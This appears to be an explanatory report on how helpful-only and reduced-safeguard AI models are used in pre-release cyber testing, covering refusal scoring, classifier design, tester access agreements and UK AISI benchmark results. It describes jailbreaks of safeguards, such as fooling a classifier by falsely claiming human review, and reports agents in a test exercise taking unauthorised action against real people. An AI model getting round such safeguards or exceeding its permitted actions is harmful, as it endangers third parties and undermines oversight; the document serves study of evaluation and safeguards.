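# Helpful-only and reduced-safeguard models in pre-deployment cyber testing

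## What a helpful-only model is and why cyber testers want one

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If asked to break into a stranger's server, it will usually try, whereas the ordinary commercial version will usually refuse. Developers keep helpful-only models in-house or lend them to a few outside testers, mainly to find out how much a model could help with something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

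Much of this testing happens before a model goes on sale. The developer runs its own hacking tests and may give early access to private testing firms and two government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The easiest tests are short puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text. The hardest are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model must attack in many steps. A zero on any of these tests is hard to interpret, because a model scores zero whether it declines the task or lacks the skill to do it.

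Testers get round this with a reduced-safeguard version, meaning any version with fewer protections than the public release. A helpful-only model is one kind. People often confuse it with the normal model running without its outside filters, or with the looser version that some companies offer to vetted security professionals. Companies' own wording is sometimes ambiguous. In July 2026 OpenAI explained that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, and described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". That phrase could describe either a helpful-only model or a normal model with some protection switched off.

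### What stands between a request and an answer

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, divides protections into three kinds: safeguards that change the model itself, filters around the model, and controls on who may use it. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

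Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, including refusals of requests for things like ransomware. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which human or AI graders score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also teach "safe completion", where the model helps with the harmless part of a request and leaves out the operational detail. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such methods "modify surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities", and that further fine-tuning can undo them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, can also defeat them. Helpful-only testing depends on the fact that a model trained to refuse to write exploits can still have the skill to write them.

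Cyber classifiers are separate filters that detect and block hacking-related requests or outputs. OpenAI uses several with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its first model to reach the top "Critical" level for hacking ability. According to the model's safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns a sensitive subject. If it does, a second model, trained for this task, sorts the response by threat category and blocks it if it is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it writes. If the activations look like the start of something harmful, the system pauses the output while another check runs.

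These filters catch requests the model should have refused. For users outside its vetted programme, OpenAI also sets them to block some work the model isn't trained to refuse, such as large-scale automated vulnerability hunting or building exploit chains. Switching the filters off therefore lets testers attempt more tasks, even if the refusal training is unchanged.

Repeated attempts to chain exploits can trigger a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, after which OpenAI may limit, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI has also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can enable for accounts that look risky. The stricter boundary rules out most of the dual-use work (work useful for both attack and defence) that the standard one allows, so two customers of the same public release may get quite different answers to the same question.

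Passing an identity check, by contrast, loosens the limits. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, also called Daybreak, organisations apply on behalf of their teams and individuals verify who they are. In return, they get help with authorised defensive work that the filters would otherwise block. Monitoring continues, and the highest-risk requests stay blocked. Before Astra, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) had already described refusal training, detection systems that block a request or reroute it to a weaker model, enforcement against abusers, and a planned trusted-access programme.

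The four versions differ in which of these layers they keep.

| Version | Refusal training | Cyber classifiers | Account restrictions | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Absent | Usually off in capability tests | Developer selects the tester | Developer selects the tester |
| Classifiers-off configuration | Present | Off | Developer selects the tester | Developer selects the tester |
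| Trusted-access configuration | Present, perhaps relaxed | On, with some blocks lifted | On | Required |
| Public release | Present | On | On | Not needed for standard access |

The top row includes the word "usually" because refusal training and classifiers can be removed separately. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of Astra (saved states of the model from its training) before release, one ordinary and one helpful-only. It ran its capability tests with the production classifiers off. Government testers have also turned classifiers off for cyber tests. OpenAI (2026) reported in a post on third-party testing that UK AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, in a test that began in July 2026. NIST reports that for one comparison CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards of US closed-weight models, whose developers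 keep the trained parameters private. Neither change removes a model's refusal training, so the model can still refuse requests.

A helpful-only model probably differs from the released model in more than its refusals. OpenAI gives scores for both versions on two of the biology tests in the Astra card. The helpful-only model did slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better at predicting which cells a set of bat coronaviruses can enter (0.45 against 0.42). The differences are small and may be noise, but removing only the refusals shouldn't lower a score at all.

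Researchers who work with open models face a harder version of the problem. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) compares official models such as Google's Gemma 4 with "uncensored" derivatives that volunteers have altered to refuse less. The paper warns that these pairs "are not clean causal counterfactuals for safety alignment". If the altered model hacks better, the cause may be fewer refusals or something else about the alteration.

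### "Cannot" and "will not" look the same on a scoresheet

Refusals can hide a model's hacking skill. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other models on 20 hacking challenges, five times each, and recorded refusals separately from successes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every time, with the same one-line apology. If the paper had recorded only solved tasks, the model would have appeared unable to hack. Yet in November 2025 OpenAI had reported that it scored 76% on the company's own capture-the-flag challenges, up from 27% for GPT-5 that August. The two sets of challenges differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the model's lack of successes in the paper clearly reflects its unwillingness and is almost no evidence about its skill.

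A tester can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed refusal rate, because the rate varies with the circumstances. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* reports a further run of 800 attempts by eight models, in which GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate, at 62%. Thirteen of GPT-5.2's refusals came after it had identified its environment as a live production system.

A prompt's wording also affects whether a model refuses it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in which every participant was defending a network. The models still refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such words. Refusal rates also differed between models. The model classed in the study as safety-focused refused 19.5% of requests,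 and the open-source one refused 6.6%. Offensive cyber tests are full of this vocabulary, so refusals will tend to fall on particular tasks and models, which skews both the total score and the ranking.

### Three ways to score a refusal

Suppose a test has N tasks, of which the model solves s and refuses r. A tester who has only the refusing version can report three different numbers. A biology test in the Astra card illustrates the arithmetic. It has 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. OpenAI gives Astra a raw score of 63.33% and a refusal-adjusted score of 90.00%, which doesn't count refusals as failures of ability. OpenAI doesn't publish the counts, but the raw score works out to 38 questions solved and the adjusted score to 54, so Astra refused 16.

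| Score | Formula | Worked example | What it assumes about the refused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | s/N | 38/60 = 63.3% | The model would have failed all of them |
| Refusals excluded | s/(N − r) | 38/44 = 86.4% | The model would have done as well as on the rest |
| Upper bound | (s + r)/N | 54/60 = 90.0% | The model would have solved all of them |

The choice of score can determine whether a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI compares results on this test with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra falls short on the raw score but passes on the two adjusted scores. To reach 80%, it would have needed to solve 48 questions, including at least 10 of the 16 it refused. The scores alone don't show whether it could have done so. On the three other tests that OpenAI uses for the same risk level, the raw and adjusted scores fall on the same side of the threshold, so the choice doesn't affect the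 result.

Readers also need to check which adjustment a tester has made. OpenAI's figure is the upper bound, which counts both outright refusals and safe completions as successes. SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores, in the same document, have a label that sounds much like OpenAI's, but they exclude refusals from the count, as in the middle row of the table.

Each method can mislead. Leaving refusals out is fair only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others, which the vocabulary effect makes doubtful because the refused tasks are likely to be the most overtly offensive ones. The upper bound rises when a model refuses more. OpenAI notes that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these biology tests, and attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, so those jumps are not good evidence of new skill.

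A model that refuses everything, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did in the refusal study, has a raw score of 0%, an upper bound of 100%, and an undefined middle score (zero divided by zero). Because the model never attempted the test, no formula can measure its ability from the results.

A helpful-only model is useful in practice because when r is zero, all three formulas reduce to s/N, so testers don't have to choose between them. OpenAI uses such models to test for the most dangerous biological skills because, it says, it has trained its ordinary models to refuse many of the relevant tasks.

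### Refusals compound over a long attack

A refusal on a quiz affects only one question, but a refusal during a long attack can end the whole attempt, because each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose a cyber range requires 32 steps in a row and a model has a 2% chance of refusing at each step. About 52% of runs (0.98^32) would finish without a refusal, and nearly half would stop for a reason unrelated to skill. On a 60-question quiz, the same refusal rate would affect about one question. The result is very sensitive to the assumed rate. At 0.5% per step, about 85% of runs would finish without a refusal, and at 5% only 19% would.

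In practice, refusals at different steps aren't independent. A model that objects to the whole exercise will often refuse at the start, in which case a longer task adds little to the chance of refusal, and an agent may carry on after a refusal or get another try. But when classifiers outside the model scan every message, each message is another chance to be blocked. Astra's filters specifically target chained exploit development, which is what a long attack consists of.

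The scoring formulas also work less well for long attacks than for a quiz. To extend the illustration, suppose that 50 of 100 runs would succeed if nothing interrupted them and the other 50 would get stuck after five steps, so the true success rate is 50%. With a 2% chance of refusal per step, about 26 of the good runs finish and 24 end in refusal. Of the bad runs, about 45 get stuck and 5 end in refusal. The raw score is 26%, and the upper bound is 55%. Leaving out refused runs gives 26 out of 71, or 37%, which is well below the true rate. Good runs last longer and so have more chances to hit a refusal, which means the excluded runs are mostly good ones. Excluding refusals may look like the most reasonable correction, but it can understate what the model can do in long attacks.

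### Three questions a cyber test can answer

Testers want safeguards removed so they can learn what the model can do. They need a version that doesn't refuse, with the filters off, and they also need good elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes extra training used to draw out a model's full ability. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers have no common standard for elicitation, which makes scores from different companies hard to compare. The "upper bound" in the scoring table is an upper bound only with respect to refusals. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound overall, since better prompting, longer runs or further fine-tuning might bring out more ability.

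Only a test of the public release, with every safeguard layer on, can measure what a member of the public can get from the model. OpenAI says that tests with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments". The safeguard gap is the difference in completed cyber tasks between a reduced-safeguard version and the public release of the same model. If the public release refuses a hacking task, the refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion, not that the model is incapable of the task.

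Testers also need to know whether an attacker can defeat the safeguards. To test this, they try to break the protected model rather than remove its protections. Some of these tests can examine a single layer of protection. When OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts against its models without their production filters, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59.0% of them and Astra resisted 91.5%. OpenAI's attacker models had written the prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models, so the older model's score may be lower than it would be on ordinary traffic.

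When OpenAI tests the whole system, it measures how much forbidden behavior a jailbreak unlocks and how much skill the model loses while jailbroken. It measures the loss with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which the model turns known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. A jailbreak that disguises the task or splits it into pieces may leave the model worse at hacking than its helpful-only version. Four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some that drew out help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it has since countered them.

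According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before they apply any safety measures, to find its maximum ability, and again afterwards, to see how far the safeguards reduce it. They then test as close to release as possible, because training since the earlier tests may have changed the model.

The relevance of a helpful-only test also depends on who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that a test should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given the actor's existing skills and resources. A novice with a copied jailbreak may get little more than the public release gives anyone. A capable group that stole the model's weights (its trained parameters) would avoid the classifiers, account rules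 and identity checks, which sit outside the weights, and could remove the remaining refusals by fine-tuning. The helpful-only result is the closest available estimate of what the model would do for that group.

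## Who supplies which model versions to government and outside testers

In the United States and Britain, AI developers give government testers access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Official statements clearly identify which companies have signed, but are much vaguer about which version of a model the testers receive.

### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST didn't mention removing safeguards.

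The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and renegotiated both agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the two older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). NIST says only that the new terms reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so an outsider can't tell whether CAISI now gets more or less access.

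NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (2026) gives the plainest official account of what developers supply: "developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". This could mean a helpful-only model, a classifiers-off configuration or even a trusted-access configuration. NIST doesn't say which developers do this, or how often. Three of the five companies with agreements signed them only in spring 2026, so the sentence probably refers mostly to the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, although a company can lend a model without a standing agreement.

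NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The count seems to include tests done after release, and NIST doesn't break it down by subject or model version, so it doesn't show how many were cyber tests of unprotected models.

NIST also does not say how many of the 40 it has published. CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them. Results for unreleased American models depend on the agreements and are harder to find. In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards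 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Staff from other agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government specialists. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the taskforce to November 2024. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which is useful for cyber work because intelligence and defence staff can try a model on problems they couldn't show to the company. Classified testing also makes publication less likely.

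### A 30-day window

In June 2026 President Trump's executive order 14409 created a second route for testing, a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to each of those models before any "trusted partners" (such as companies that run critical infrastructure) receive it.

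The length of the window was disputed. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer less, and the scheme is voluntary, as the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) points out. The time limit also doesn't determine which version the government gets. Testers could learn less about a model's hacking skill from 30 days with a version that refuses most hacking tasks than from a few days with a helpful-only one.

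The detailed rules of the White House's voluntary testing framework might answer that question. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalised the framework in August. More than a month later, it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### What UK AISI can switch off

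UK AISI has been more specific about cyber testing, in part because one of its tests went wrong. In July 2026, some AI agents in a hacking exercise took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published the following month, explains that the institute can disable developers' filters "as a trusted testing partner". The institute did so in this exercise, which covered seven models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also gave the agents open internet access. UK AISI says such choices "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations", but doesn't name other testers who make them.

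Unlike NIST, UK AISI identifies the layer it removed, which was the cyber classifiers. This suggests that it tested models with the classifiers off, not helpful-only models. UK AISI also says it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack) because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary "when using models with alignment training". This is weak further evidence that the models were not helpful-only, because alignment training covers much more than refusals, and a developer could remove a model's refusals while keeping the rest of that training.

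### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they provided

The fullest lists of what testers receive come from the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September, describe the companies' work with the US and UK governments. Anthropic doesn't specify which institute received what, and OpenAI's detailed list covers only UK AISI.

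| | OpenAI to UK AISI | Anthropic to CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | "Helpful-only" variants with certain guardrails removed | Versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded; helpful-only variants |
| Safeguards | Unreleased prototypes; selected protections and account bans switched off | Unreleased prototypes, including several early versions of its classifiers |
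| View into the filters | The written reasoning of OpenAI's safety-monitoring models | Direct access to classifier scores |
| Internal documents | Policy guidance on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports and detailed content policies |
| Contact | Roughly weekly meetings | Daily contact in critical phases |

Most of these items help a tester break safeguards rather than measure a model's skill. If OpenAI's system can't ban an account, a tester can make hundreds of failed attempts without starting again. A classifier score shows whether a reworded prompt has come closer to getting through, where an ordinary attacker would see only another refusal. Anthropic says the range of versions let testers build an attack against an unprotected model, then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. With a helpful-only model, testers can compare what a jailbreak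 extracts with what the model would produce if it never refused.

The companies benefited from providing this access. Government testers found they could get past an early Anthropic classifier by falsely claiming a human had reviewed the content. One of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI describes the "in-depth model access" it received from both companies as necessary for the work.

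The two posts contain less information about cyber capability than they appear to. OpenAI's list covers only biological misuse. The company says CAISI had been evaluating its models' cyber skills for more than a year, but doesn't say which versions CAISI used. It also says that CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released system. This work tested the product for security flaws and didn't measure how well the model itself could hack. CAISI found two flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of the report.

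Anthropic's post is broader, since it says helpful-only variants enabled "capability benchmarking" and doesn't limit this to biology. Its phrase "completely unprotected versions" is ambiguous, because the post is largely about classifiers and the phrase could mean an ordinary model without them. OpenAI's wording is also unclear, because a helpful-only model with "certain guardrails removed" presumably keeps others.

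Both companies have supplied UK AISI with helpful-only models, and Anthropic appears to have supplied CAISI with them too. But when UK AISI describes a particular cyber test, it refers to disabled classifiers. "Safeguards removed" on a cyber result therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had lost its refusal training.

### Private testers

Private firms depend on whatever terms each developer offers. The helpful-only checkpoint of Astra that SecureBio received, for example, was for biology tests.

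In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. They can also talk to the engineers responsible. In some respects this goes further than anything OpenAI said it gave UK AISI in 2025. But the first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, including whether a model might secretly work against its developer. The four don't include specialist hacking testers such as Irregular, so the agreements don't show what access a cyber firm gets. The checkpoints may also be ordinary ones with their refusals intact.

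Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is unusually clear about publication. Apollo is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

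These terms leave OpenAI with considerable control, but a reader will at least know where something is missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of firms, but complains that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

### The European code

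The European Union has gone further than either government in writing down which version testers should get. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Its chairs drafted it assuming there would be about 5 to 15 such developers, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

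Measure 3.5 of the chapter covers monitoring after release. Companies that sign are to give independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. A company that has never trained a helpful-only model need not make one. It can offer whichever version has the fewest mitigations, perhaps an ordinary model with the classifiers off.

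Appendix 3.5 separately requires companies to have independent external evaluators test their models. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, summarises two exemptions. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could matter a good deal for cyber. If a company relies on benchmark scores that refusals have lowered, two models could have similar scores but differ widely once someone removes the refusals.

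The code's first draft mentioned the EU's AI Office as a possible tester before release, The Decoder reported. The final code requires independent external evaluators, so a company can comply without sending a helpful-only model to any government.

In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the "Paris call", a looser international pledge that commits them to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US government, Google and Meta have not signed, and it isn't yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

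### Britain loses early access, then regains it

Voluntary access can end quickly. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without UK AISI having had the chance to test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States.

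Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites an unnamed senior official as saying that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official added that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. De Zoete's letter confirms that UK AISI tested Astra before its release, which is compatible with that policy if American testers went first. It is less clear whether the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision, which had come to light weeks before Politico's report.

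The administration then appears to have withdrawn the request. The Telegraph reported the withdrawal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but neither the administration nor the two companies had confirmed it when that summary appeared. The evidence that access resumed is firmer. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the same month that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others or say which versions the institute had. He added in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that when you rely on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ...".

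### How much access should testers have?

Theft is the most serious reason for developers to be careful with these models. A thief who copied an ordinary model's weights would still have to remove its refusals, whereas a helpful-only model would be ready to use. Each additional organisation that holds a copy, or can reach one over a network, gives thieves another target. In October 2026, US agencies advised operators testing agents "with reduced safeguards" to watch for any channel through which someone could copy the weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

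Lending out such a model also creates a risk of misuse, by a dishonest employee of the testing organisation or, as UK AISI discovered, by the model itself. Confidentiality is another concern, because the material that helps testers most includes lists of known vulnerabilities and descriptions of how the filters work, which would be just as useful to attackers and competitors. Access can also take extra work to set up. OpenAI says it had to do custom engineering to give UK AISI deeper and more secure access.

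The best evidence for giving testers more access comes from the developers. Anthropic writes that deeper access lets government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says UK AISI found failures that an outsider would have had much more trouble finding. Both were describing tests of safeguards, however. For capability tests, the argument is that when a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it.

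Critics worry more about who controls access than about how much access testers get. The Associated Press notes that the big developers can limit what private evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations. Government testing could provide a check on that, and OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI. But CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Federation of American Scientists sees a similar weakness in the classified process, where the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers as third-party assessors, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

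Some of the missing information would be easy to release and carry little risk. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI argues that evaluators should disclose the system they tested, the tools it had, the methods they used to draw out its abilities and the resources available. UK AISI's account of its July exercise partly does this by naming two of the models and explaining that they had internet access and no cyber classifiers. NIST's statement about "reduced or removed safeguards" doesn't identify any models. Evaluators could state in one line whether a model was helpful-only or merely had its filters off, and this seems unlikely to help anyone steal it.

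## What UK and US government tests measured with safeguards off

Government testers haven't always disclosed which version of a model they tested. In two joint reports from late 2024, the US and UK institutes wrote little about which safeguards were on during the hacking tests. By the second half of 2026, both stated plainly that they had turned safeguards off. This information matters more now than it did in 2024 because, over those two years, models went from solving beginners' puzzles to taking over a simulated company network.

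### The joint tests of 2024

In autumn 2024, the two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. US AISI (now CAISI) used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. UK AISI used 47 challenges, including 32 private ones that models were less likely to have seen in training.

In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI say they tested a pre-deployment version, but they call it by the same name as the model Anthropic released. They tested its safeguards separately, and in the cyber chapters they don't mention whether Anthropic had removed any for the hacking tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) were a little more specific about o1, warning that their version "did not have the full set of mitigations" planned for the public release. They didn't list the missing ones, which could have been refusal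 training, outside filters or both.

The institutes don't discuss refusals in either report's cyber chapter. Under US AISI's rules, an attempt failed if the model sent 100 messages without submitting the flag, so a refusal would have counted the same as a lack of skill. The headline measure, Pass@10, partly reduces this problem because it counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. A model that refused half its attempts at random would refuse all ten on only about one task in a thousand (0.5^10), although it would have fewer real tries at the hard tasks. A model that always refused a particular task would still score zero on it. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the American o1 runs and could have spotted refusals, but US AISI didn't publish a count.

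The copy of o1 that OpenAI supplied also often made errors in calling tools and formatting its replies. At each step of these tests, the tester's software sends the model the task and a record of everything so far, the model replies with a command, and the software runs the command in an isolated environment and returns the output. Errors in the reply can prevent the software from running the command. The institutes rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They ran the full tests, found that some problems remained, made more fixes using a separate set of practice tasks, and ran the full tests again.

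Even so, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench tasks, compared with 35% for the best of the older models, and it was the only model to solve three of the cryptography challenges. It did less well on the British tasks, solving 79% of those at the easiest level, while Claude solved 90%. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary for general readers, reports that o1 solved 36% of tasks at the next level up and the best other model solved 46%. The technical report gives o1's score as 36% in its results chapter but 46% in its opening summary, which would make the two models equal. There were only 13 tasks at that level, so the discrepancy amounts to about one task.

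The faults probably lowered o1's scores, and the lack of mitigations probably raised them, if it had any effect. The institutes didn't measure either effect. They say a version better adapted to using tools might have done better on many of the tests, and UK AISI says it didn't have time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. The results, which come from a version no customer used, are therefore best read as a minimum for what o1 could do.

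### How UK AISI's puzzles and ranges work

In UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the model is often given little more than the location of a hidden string, or flag, and an instruction to find it. The model works from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and it can write Python scripts and use Ghidra, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code. Tasks include forging a security certificate and breaking out of a restricted part of a computer's file system. Software marks the answer by checking whether the model has produced the right string.

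Experts rate each task by the experience a person would need to solve it. The levels are technical non-expert (such as a software engineer with little security knowledge), apprentice (one to three years in security), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert. In 2024 most tasks were at the two easiest levels. By July 2026 UK AISI had 96 tasks, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and used 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Only eight of those 70 were at expert level, so a percentage for that level depends on very few tasks.

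A capture-the-flag task tests one or two skills. To test whether a model can combine such skills, UK AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts inside the network with no login credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database.

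UK AISI usually gives a model ten runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). At list prices, a run that used the whole budget cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. UK AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. When a run stalls, the score alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. If safeguards are on, the run may also have stalled because the model refused or was blocked.

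### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Until 2025, no model could solve an expert-level task. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, UK AISI estimated that models were completing about half of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In April 2026, two models far exceeded that trend.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens for each. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in three of its ten runs. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. UK AISI notes that it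 got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

Later that month, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and got similar results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Mythos Preview's score is lower than the 73% UK AISI had reported for it a few weeks earlier, perhaps because the set of tasks had changed. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs.

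In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher counts for both models.

| | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos Preview, May | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, runs finished | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, runs finished | None | 3 of 10 | None | Not reported |

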